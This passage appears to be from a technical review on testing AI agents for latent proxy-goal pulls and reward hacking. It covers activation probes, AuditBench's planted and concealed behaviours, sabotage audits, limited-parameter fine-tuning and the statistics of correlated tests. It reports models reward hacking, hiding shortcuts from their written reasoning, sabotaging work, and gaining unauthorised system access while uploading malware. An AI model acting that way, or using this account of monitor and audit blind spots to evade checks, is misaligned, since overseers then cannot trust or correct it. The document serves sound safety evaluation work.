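These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.89. The classifiers also learned to recognise which data a model had trained on, so they may respond to other differences between the two datasets, such as style. To check this, a tester could train another version of the model on harmless examples written in the style of the hacking data and see whether the monitor flags its answers.

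The signal was strongest early in Llama's written reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that checked only the first part of an answer would have worked better on Llama than on Qwen.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) applies the same kind of monitor to agents in a text-based household game with added tempting actions, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete. This setting is closer to a test for latent pull, because an agent can't show a tendency to hack until such an action is available.

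The monitor's reading did not rank the agents by how much they hacked, so a tester who used it to decide which agent was more dangerous would have picked the wrong one. The Qwen version trained only on hacking examples had the highest average reading, but the version trained on half hacking and half ordinary examples took far more of the tempting actions, which made up 45% of its behaviour by the paper's measure.

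Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict whether a Qwen agent's next action would be an exploit. They compared the hack reading alone with versions that added entropy (how uncertain the model was about its next word) and facts about the situation, such as the previous action. All three comparisons below use the same 184 exploits.

| Information used | AUROC | Gain in average precision over guessing | Exploits caught by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps |
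|---|---|---|---|
| Hack reading | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Hack reading and entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
| All internal signals and the situation | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

The researchers emphasise the third column, where adding entropy helped. On the other two measures, the hack reading alone did best. Adding entropy and context clearly helped predict a broader category of bad actions, which included invalid moves, raising the gain in average precision from 0.020 to 0.164. Entropy and context therefore seem more useful for predicting mistakes in general than for predicting exploits.

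False alarms would be a serious problem in practice because exploits made up only about 2.5% of steps. Flagging a fifth of all steps would catch 68% of exploits, but only about one flagged step in twelve would come before an exploit. This could still be acceptable if the flag only triggered a second check that takes little compute.

Wilhelm and Kao also steered agents away from the hack direction. This reduced exploits in some of the versions trained on mixed data, which suggests that the direction influenced their behaviour. But the effect was not general enough to make steering a dependable test or remedy.

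### When reading the output works just as well

A probe can be extremely accurate without giving the tester any new information. In one example, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on arithmetic with a faulty checker that accepted both the right answer and the number you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt showed that wrong number as a previous attempt, and within about five training steps the model stopped calculating and just copied it.

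A linear probe on the model's activations separated hacked answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. However, a simple program that checked whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because leaving out the subtractions usually makes the result larger. The probe scored only 0.565 before the model had written anything, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

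A stricter checker required several lines of working, which should have encouraged a better-disguised hack. The model never learned one, and its honest accuracy improved instead. The experiment used one small model with one training run per setting, so larger models may well learn hacks that are harder to detect. But the result shows why researchers should always compare a probe's accuracy with that of the simplest check on the output.

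Internal readings of latent pull should be compared with behavioural tests. A tester could take a set of agents that pass their nominal tests, run distractor probes on all of them, and use the results to predict which agents will choose the proxy in a new set of distinguishing situations. The tester would then add the activation reading and see whether the predictions improve at the same false-alarm rate. None of the experiments above made this comparison. Internal readings are most likely to help where behavioural tests are weakest, such as when a model recognises the test, a realistic distinguishing situation is too expensive to build, or nobody can easily check the output.

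### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easier to read than activations and can provide strong evidence of a pull. For example, if a model writes that its program doesn't solve the task but the tests will accept it anyway, a tester has little need for a probe to detect the pull.

Beigi and colleagues found that such admissions became more common during training. On a fixed set of hacked programs, the share of the model's reasoning that acknowledged the output was wrong rose from 11% at step 40 to 74% at step 200. But the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems left out about a third of the exploit explanations it gave when questioned directly. When the answers showed an ability that the written reasoning didn't, the activation vectors usually still detected it.

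Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning.

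A tester should therefore treat a mention of the proxy in the model's reasoning as much stronger evidence than the lack of one. The tester should also find out whether the developer ever trained on that reasoning, because if so, the lack of a mention is even weaker evidence. Probes call for the same caution because a developer who trains a model to lower a probe's reading may teach the model to represent the proxy in a way the probe can't detect.

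### Whether a probe can recover a goal at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that many different networks can pursue the same goal, so there may be no common internal sign of it for a probe to find. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. To demonstrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable estimate, both kinds of classifier did no better than guessing.

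This experiment's classifiers take the raw weights of separately trained networks as input, while activation probes like those described above usually take the activity of one network in many situations. Raw weights are particularly hard to compare because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output. Within a single trained network, the units stay where they are, so the same pattern of activity can keep the same meaning from one maze to the next. This is why the edits to the maze and Sokoban agents worked. Their success shows that a probe can recover and change some of what guides a particular agent, even if the same vector would be useless in another.

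But the objection applies again when the tester needs examples of the pull itself, because an agent with a latent pull by definition doesn't show it in nominal tests. If the tester already has examples of the agent choosing the proxy, a behavioural test has found the pull, and the probe is useful mainly for monitoring. If not, the tester might train the pull into a copy of the agent and build the probe from that. The probe then has to work on the original agent, which may represent the pull differently. The reward-hacking monitors did transfer to new versions of the same base model, but all of those versions had trained on some of the same kind of hacking data, so the result doesn't show that a planted pull looks like one that arose by accident.

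Labelling the situation is safer than labelling the behaviour. The tester can record where the dish is in each maze, find the agent's representation of that location, and steer it to see whether the agent follows. This requires no earlier example of the agent going to the dish and no second network.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise two further difficulties that affect even a single agent. One network may pursue the same goal through several mechanisms, as the maze agent probably did with the cheese, so a probe that finds nothing may have missed a mechanism. And a goal may not be fully represented inside the agent. Their example is a mouse that reliably finds cheese but represents only something yellow. The CoinRun actor may represent even less, since a rule of moving right requires no representation of a destination. A probe for the end of the level could therefore find nothing in an actor that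 runs there every time.

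## How many planted cases the tests find

Nobody knows how many ordinary agents that pass their nominal tests have a latent attraction to a proxy goal, so a tester who finds three can't tell how many were missed. Measuring a test's catch rate therefore requires known cases. In simple games, researchers can create them by choosing the training levels, for example by always putting the coin at the end. With language models, they usually plant a hidden behaviour in a finished model, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is then tries to identify it.

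### How AuditBench plants and hides behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and others write programs that merely reproduce the expected test answers when a programming problem is impossible.

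The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the investigation too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess. One version of this training used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers with the confessions removed. The other used KTO, which also shows the model its original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO reduced confessions further. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

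The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and set the target model's system prompt, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model in each configuration, so each success rate in the table below comes from 896 runs across all 56 models.

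| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text, such as the opening of a memo, outside the usual chat format. Prefilling forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. Petri is an automated auditor that holds long conversations with the target, and the investigator could read the 50 conversations that Petri's judge rated most suspicious. Honesty steering uses a vector computed from the difference between the target's activations for an honest answer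 and a dishonest one.

The results behind these averages varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With Petri transcripts, the counts were 37 and 41. Deference to users is one of the planted behaviours closest to seeking a grader's approval, so a tester interested in that proxy might prefer Petri despite its lower average. With only 14 behaviours, the ranking of tools depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers chose.

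### The effect of the planting method

Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on synthetic documents and then trained against confession with SFT, and in 82.6% when KTO was used instead of SFT. It helped much less with models trained on transcripts. On the transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

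The 86.6% figure is probably a poor guide to how often a test would catch a latent pull. The document-trained models were trained on thousands of texts describing their own behaviour, so when given an unfinished text to continue, they may just have produced another of the same kind. An agent that acquires a pull through reward has usually not been trained on such descriptions. Models trained on transcripts are a somewhat better comparison because they learned from examples of the behaviour itself.

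The tools that read or change internal activity also worked best on the easiest models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models with SFT, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models trained with KTO.

### Why useful tools did not help the investigator

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found several causes.

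The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also used prefilling poorly, often starting the target's response with words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model removed much of this difficulty by automatically generating many varied prompts.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. After reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

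The investigator also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model directly described the planted behaviour, growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but the investigator took it for sycophancy. For the model that reproduced test answers, an internal tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

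Tools helped most when their output suggested a specific question to ask. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features with readable labels, raised this to 8. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14.

A better-designed tool can also find the behaviour much more often. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a different honesty-steering method found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool. The low score is therefore specific to the original implementation of honesty steering, although nobody has shown that the new method works as well on the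 harder, transcript-trained models.

### What the success rate measures

AuditBench measures how often the investigator can name a planted behaviour when told that there is one, whereas a catch rate measures how often agents are flagged. Naming can be harder than flagging, because an auditor may notice that something is wrong without working out what. But the investigator also gets ten guesses and knows there is something to find, which makes the task easier. AuditBench's 35.5% could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which the same investigator would flag these models.

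Sheshadri and colleagues did not ask the investigator to audit any clean models, so their results provide no false-alarm rate. They told the investigator that the target has a planted behaviour and encouraged it to report close to the maximum number of candidates, so it would probably have submitted several guesses for a clean model too. If any submitted guess counted as a flag, the test would then flag nearly every model.

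Many of the planted behaviours also differ from latent attraction to a proxy goal. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary replies, so a model with one of them might fail a reasonable nominal test. Few of the 14 behaviours involve sacrificing a true goal for something that accompanied it in training.

### Blind audits with human investigators

An earlier experiment used a planted objective much closer to a pull toward approval. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues first taught a language model about errors in reward models, which predict human ratings and supply the score in training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. They report that the model also began to show other behaviours that it believed reward models score highly, including ones that its training had never reinforced. Four teams investigated the model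 without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Because all four studied the same model, the result doesn't show what fraction of such models an audit would catch.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and gave them to a human auditor, along with two benign models as controls. Petri first produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions. The auditor then had two hours to examine the results.

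The auditor classified all five models correctly. It estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur would try to sabotage the company, and a less than 50% chance for each benign model. The benign models still raised some concerns that a real audit would have had to follow up. With so few models, the rates are very uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a catch rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on the two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

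Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of them. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in scattered ways that raised the averages. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Testers looking for a latent attraction should do the same, because a behaviour that appears in only a few situations will barely change an average.

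The saboteurs were also relatively easy to detect. The researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing, and all of them sometimes took openly destructive actions. Small errors that looked like honest mistakes would have been much harder to catch.

False alarms can be common when an AI system audits models alone. *RSI Control* (2026) reports that an AI auditor named planted objectives in a third of runs but had a false-positive rate of 36% on benign models, mostly because it mistook the effects of narrow training for something planted.

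### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

A tester may be able to detect a hidden behaviour without finding the situation that triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that already has a behaviour needs less training to show it openly than a model without it.

They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. If $p$ is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. At intermediate values, a model with the hidden behaviour should learn more. To adjust for how hard the behaviour is to learn, the researchers calculate

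$$R=\frac{e(M_{t,p},D)}{e(M_{t,1},D)},$$

where $e$ measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour in dataset $D$ after $t$ training steps. The numerator is for a model with a fraction $p$ of its weights updated, and the denominator is for the same model with all of them updated.

The researchers made five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies, and trained a matching well-behaved control for each. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the models from their controls, but fine-tuning a limited share of the parameters separated all five pairs. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when the researchers updated between 3% and 10% of the weights.

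In another test without controls, they trained each of the five models on examples of all five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the other behaviours. The fifth, which left long tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own.

Kane and colleagues then turned to 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. These had learned their behaviours from transcripts and been trained with KTO not to confess them, the combination that was hardest to audit in the Llama versions. Before the main test, the researchers used two preregistered criteria to check whether each model showed its stated behaviour. On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the original Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points.

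Only seven of the 13 models passed. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all seven from Qwen3-14B, even though the training data was related to the planted behaviour rather than direct examples of it. For example, the data for the model sceptical of AI regulation contained text dismissing companies' internal safety checks and urging rapid deployment.

Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%, and the result applies only to models that show their behaviour strongly. Deference to users and flattery were among the behaviours that failed the check, so the method has not been tested on two of the behaviours most relevant to approval-seeking.

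The failed checks also make AuditBench's own success rates harder to interpret, because if a model hardly shows its stated behaviour, an investigator who doesn't find it hasn't clearly missed anything. The main AuditBench results use the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did. That is a weaker requirement than the preregistered check, so weak planting may account for some of the investigator's failures.

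Another limitation is that each AuditBench model was compared with the original Qwen3-14B, which had received none of the extra training. A model that has already learned one strange behaviour may learn others faster too. The experiment with five models and five behaviours makes this less likely, but repeating it with the AuditBench models would be a better test.

The method also worked on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and it learned to do so openly with fewer updated weights than two other models needed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights updated, its score $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had already discovered both tendencies, so the experiments show that the method can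 confirm a suspicion, but they don't show that it would find an unknown behaviour.

A tester could apply this method to latent attraction by training one copy of an agent on a few examples of choosing the suspected proxy, and another on examples of choosing a matched neutral object. If the first copy learned much faster, that would suggest the agent was already attracted to the proxy. The tester would still have to name the proxy first, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

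### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than real ones because the training that creates them is narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours and found that comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning could reveal what it had been trained on. But an auditor of a real model may have no suitable earlier version to compare it with, and an attraction to a proxy goal that develops gradually in ordinary training may not leave such a concentrated trace.

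Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They taught small models false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. For each behaviour they used seven training methods, adjusting the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 more models to imitate the outputs of models with these behaviours (distillation).

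With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers built the behaviour into the model's original preference training, which is probably closer to how an accidental behaviour would arise. Mixing unrelated data into the training, a common suggestion for making planted behaviours more realistic, did not consistently make them harder to find.

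These differences are a good reason to distrust a catch rate based on a single planting method, but they mainly concern internal tools. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers excluded cases that were easy to detect from ordinary output, so the study doesn't show whether behavioural tests have the same problem.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models that had learned to answer questions about buying a car with a single yes or no. When asked to explain a decision, a model with this training gave no reasons, so the auditor lost evidence that a normal model might have provided.

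They also audited 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. Among the race-biased models, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among the gender-biased models, those that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. So a tester can't correct for damage to a model's abilities by assuming that it always makes detection easier or always harder.

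Planting can also leave accidental clues. In an early version of AuditBench, an error in the KTO data caused some models to continue past the end of their replies and write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, then corrected the data and repeated their experiments. An auditor asked only to separate altered models from clean ones could have used this defect without learning anything about the planted behaviours.

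More fundamentally, training a model to behave as if it had a goal may only give it a habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs, so a model trained to lie may do so by simple reflex instead of deceiving strategically. Similarly, a model trained to reproduce test answers may do so automatically, without being drawn to high scores in other situations. The model in the 2025 auditing game is better evidence of attraction to a proxy goal because it sought reward models' approval in ways it had not been trained to.

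Audits of real models can miss serious behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. In the most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but its pre-release audits did not reveal how severe the problem was. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

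The behaviour was therefore common in the right situation, and the audits missed it because they never created that situation. These incidents show why good results on planted behaviours may not carry over to real ones. People who plant a behaviour know when it should appear and can check that it does, while an accidental behaviour may depend on a context nobody has considered. The incidents weren't clear cases of attraction to a proxy, however, and they don't give a catch rate, since nobody knows how many other behaviours the audits missed.

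Researchers could reduce this difference by planting the cause of a pull instead of the behaviour. They could train one group of agents with a proxy that always accompanies reward and another with the same proxy placed at random, then keep the agents that pass their nominal tests. They would use reserved situations, where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions, to find out which agents had acquired the pull. Investigators who hadn't seen those results would then test both groups, and checking their answers against the results would give a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. This takes little compute in a maze but a lot for a large language model, where each additional agent may need another full run of reinforcement learning.

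## Combining the tests and interpreting a clean result

A tester usually has several kinds of test and limited resources, so it makes sense to start with the tests that use the fewest resources per run and save the more demanding ones for proxies that have already produced a signal.

### An order of work

| Step | When the tester can stop |
|---|---|
| List the suspected proxies and rank them | People and a strong language model, working separately, add no prominent feature to the list |
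| Run distractor probes on the highest-ranked proxies | The agent passes the capability check, and the whole interval for each proxy's lead over the neutral object lies below a limit that the tester set beforehand |
| Where a probe gave a signal, edit one feature at a time | Moving one feature, or a bundle that the tester can't split, reproduces the behaviour, and a placebo edit does not |
| Widen the search with lures | Several new kinds of context in a row bring out nothing new |
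| Read internal states to choose further tests | The readings suggest no situation that the tester hasn't tried |
| Confirm on fresh situations, with the scoring rule fixed | The effect appears again, or fails to appear in enough runs that it should have |

A rough calculation can help with the first step. If one person lists 12 proxies and another lists 10, with 8 in common, the standard capture-recapture estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they named 14, so about one is missing. But people tend to think of the same obvious features, so the true number is probably higher.

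The lures should still be run when the distractor probes come back clean. Internal readings can add to the list of suspected proxy goals, but a reading that shows nothing shouldn't remove one. For a language model, the edits can include training copies on opposite beliefs about the grader. This takes much more work than changing the prompt, so it is best kept for models where approval is seriously suspected of being the proxy goal.

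Confirmed attraction to the proxy goal is a good reason to stop testing and fix the agent, but a clean result at any step only supports moving on. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) follows a broadly similar sequence, from fixed tests for known risks, through monitoring during training and deployment, to adversarial auditing.

### What a flag and a clean result are worth

Suppose that 1,000 agents pass their nominal tests and 100 of them have a latent pull. All 1,000 then take a test with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The test flags 60 of the 100 agents with a pull and 90 of the 900 without one, for a total of 150. The 850 agents it clears include the other 40 with a pull. The table repeats the calculation for a population in which only 10 agents have a pull.

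| | 100 of 1,000 agents have a pull | 10 of 1,000 agents have a pull |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with a pull | 60 | 6 |
| Flagged, without a pull | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flagged agents that have a pull | 40% | 5.7% |
| Cleared, with a pull | 40 | 4 |
| Cleared, without a pull | 810 | 891 |
| Share of cleared agents that have a pull | 4.7% | 0.45% |

When pulls are rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, which is why a flag needs confirmation before anyone retrains or discards the agent. The cleared agents in the last column look very safe, but most of that safety was there before the test. For a catch rate $c$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, a clean result changes the odds of a pull as follows:

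$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-c}{1-f}.$$

Here the multiplier is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so a clean result cuts the odds by slightly more than half. A flag multiplies them by $c/f$, which is 6. A tester can report both factors without knowing the base rate. With a catch rate of 95%, a clean result would divide the odds by 18, but the success rates of audits on planted behaviours vary too much to assume a rate that high.

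### When two tests miss the same agents

We can add a second test with the same rates and flag an agent if either test flags it. If the tests' misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the agents with a pull, so 16 go undetected instead of 40. If they miss exactly the same agents, 40 still go undetected. The share that both miss is $0.16+0.24\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 28%.

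Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. Two independent tests wrongly flag 19% of the agents without a pull, while two identical ones flag only 10%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which positive dependence helps when a single error causes failure and hurts when a redundant system fails only if all its parts do. However the tests are correlated, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 20% here. *ReAP* (2026) uses this limit for a monitor that combines two alarms.

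The tester could instead flag only the agents that both tests flag. If the tests are independent, this catches 36 of the 100 agents with a pull and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 without one, so 80% of the flags are correct. But it misses the other 64 agents with a pull, so it is suitable for confirming a suspicion but not for clearing an agent.

To estimate how much the tests' misses overlap, the tester runs both tests on the same agents, each with a planted attraction to a proxy goal, and counts how many both miss. Suppose there are 50 such agents and each test misses 20. If the misses were independent, we would expect both tests to miss the same 8 agents, but in this example they both miss 15. The second test therefore catches only 5 of the 20 agents the first missed, or 25%, although it catches 60% of all 50. The joint miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%, and it may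 be different for attractions that nobody planted.

This count must include only agents with the pull. In a group that mixes agents with and without it, any two useful tests tend to agree because both respond to the pull, so their results will look correlated even if their mistakes are unrelated. Pollanen (2026) gives a similar warning in *The Price of Correlated Tests* about estimating dependence from public benchmark scores, because differences in overall quality between models can inflate the correlation.

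In other fields, the measured overlap between evaluators' errors ranges from slight to severe. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) compared an automated auditor with a language model judge on 720 replies. The auditor misjudged 197 replies and the judge misjudged 66. Both were wrong on 27, compared with about 18 expected if their errors were independent. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two agents that triaged the same cases were both wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% expected under independence.

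*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using a different model for one agent reduced the dependence but did not remove it. A tester who has one language model write both the distractor probes and the lures will probably also get tests that tend to fail together. A behavioural test and an activation reading are more likely to fail for different reasons, but the tester can confirm this only by counting how often both miss planted cases.

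### How quickly dependence becomes expensive

Pollanen calculates the cost of dependence for a developer that releases a model only if it passes every test. In the calculation, a model's score on one test is

$$S=\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is the same for all of that model's tests and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each test. For a flawed model, $\theta$ measures how well the flaw hides from the whole set of tests. The correlation $\rho$ determines how much this shared part matters.

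In the main example, each test passes 30% of flawed models and fails 5% of good ones, and the developer has 100 flawed candidates for every good one. The developer wants a released model to have a 99% chance of being good.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Tests needed | Share of good models that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

Underestimating the correlation can also make a team much too confident in a model that passes every test. Pollanen describes a team with 500 candidates, 10 of them good, and 12 tests. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2, which would give a model that passes all 12 tests a 93.7% chance of being good. If the correlation is really 0.4, the chance is 61.6%.

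Both examples assume that good models are very rare, and a single shared factor may be too simple a model of real tests, so the numbers are not forecasts for any developer. But the examples illustrate why eight similar distractor probes could be worth much less than two tests of different kinds.

### Rare behaviour and clean trials

Suppose an agent pursues the proxy in a fraction $q$ of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it never does so in $n$ runs is

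$$(1-q)^n.$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives approximately $3/n$, since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

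A bound of 1% can be weak reassurance. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without an incident, yet it would pursue the proxy about 1,000 times in a million runs after release. If the tester sees one incident in 300 runs, the approximation in *First time seeing a rare event* gives an interval of roughly 0.03% to 1.6% for the rate.

The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper bounds for caution may backfire when the numbers go into later calculations. They recommend combining the data with prior information, which matters a great deal when there have been no events. A tester who first considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely will estimate 1 in 302 after 300 clean trials. One who starts with an expected rate of 1 in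 10,000, held about as firmly as if it came from 10,000 earlier runs, will estimate 1 in 10,300 after the same trials. The estimates differ by a factor of 34, almost entirely because of the testers' prior beliefs, so a report should state the prior as well as the count.

### More trials without the right cue

The rule of three applies only to situations like the ones in the test suite. Suppose a cue appears in 0.5% of real tasks, and the agent pursues the proxy in 80% of the tasks that contain it and in no others. The agent then pursues the proxy in 0.4% of real tasks. If the suite never contains the cue, the chance of a clean result is $(1-0)^n = 1$, however large $n$ is. After 300,000 clean trials, the tester would calculate an upper bound of 0.001%, which is 400 times lower than the agent's rate in real tasks.

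The tester would do better to spend the money on new kinds of situations. If the suite contained 300 tasks with the cue, the agent would pursue the proxy in about 240 of them.

Searches of past behaviour have the same weakness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic found the four incidents of unauthorised access by Claude models. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, in which the model also had internet access, so scanning the original transcripts more carefully could not have found it.

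Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but four out of four is consistent with a catch rate as low as 40% at the 95% confidence level. The first search had already found three of the four, so they may have been easier to find than a typical incident.

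### Counting agents or counting runs

The 300 clean trials in the earlier example all came from one agent, so the 1% bound applies only to that agent. Running 30 trials on each of 10 agents would also give 300 trials, but a sample of only 10 agents. Even if the tests detected every pull, finding none in 10 agents would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of agents that have one.

That distinction matters because training can produce rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem. If such agents were equally common in a large population, a tester who examined 300 agents from it would have a 56% chance of finding none.

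Runs of one agent may not be independent either. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 scenarios with 30 small variations each, and the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.2. The standard correction is to divide the number of runs by 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 44 independent runs. The rough upper bound is then 7% instead of 1%.

The number of runs also changes a test's catch rate. If an agent goes to the proxy in 2% of situations and one such run is enough for a flag, the test will flag it 64% of the time with 50 runs and 98% of the time with 200. More runs also increase false alarms, because an agent that isn't attracted to the proxy has more chances to make a suspicious mistake. Anyone who reports a catch rate should therefore give the number of runs per agent and the rule for combining them.

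### The cost of trying many proxies

A tester who screens 40 harmless proxies, with a false-alarm rate of 5% for each, should expect two false signals. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 40, which means much stronger evidence is needed for each proxy. In the earlier example of a rise from 3% to 6%, this raises the number of mazes needed from 750 of each kind to 1,600.

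Retesting only the proxies that gave a signal usually takes less work, but a real attraction then has to show up in both stages. If each stage independently detects it 80% of the time, both will detect it 64% of the time, so the tester may want a more lenient threshold for the first stage.

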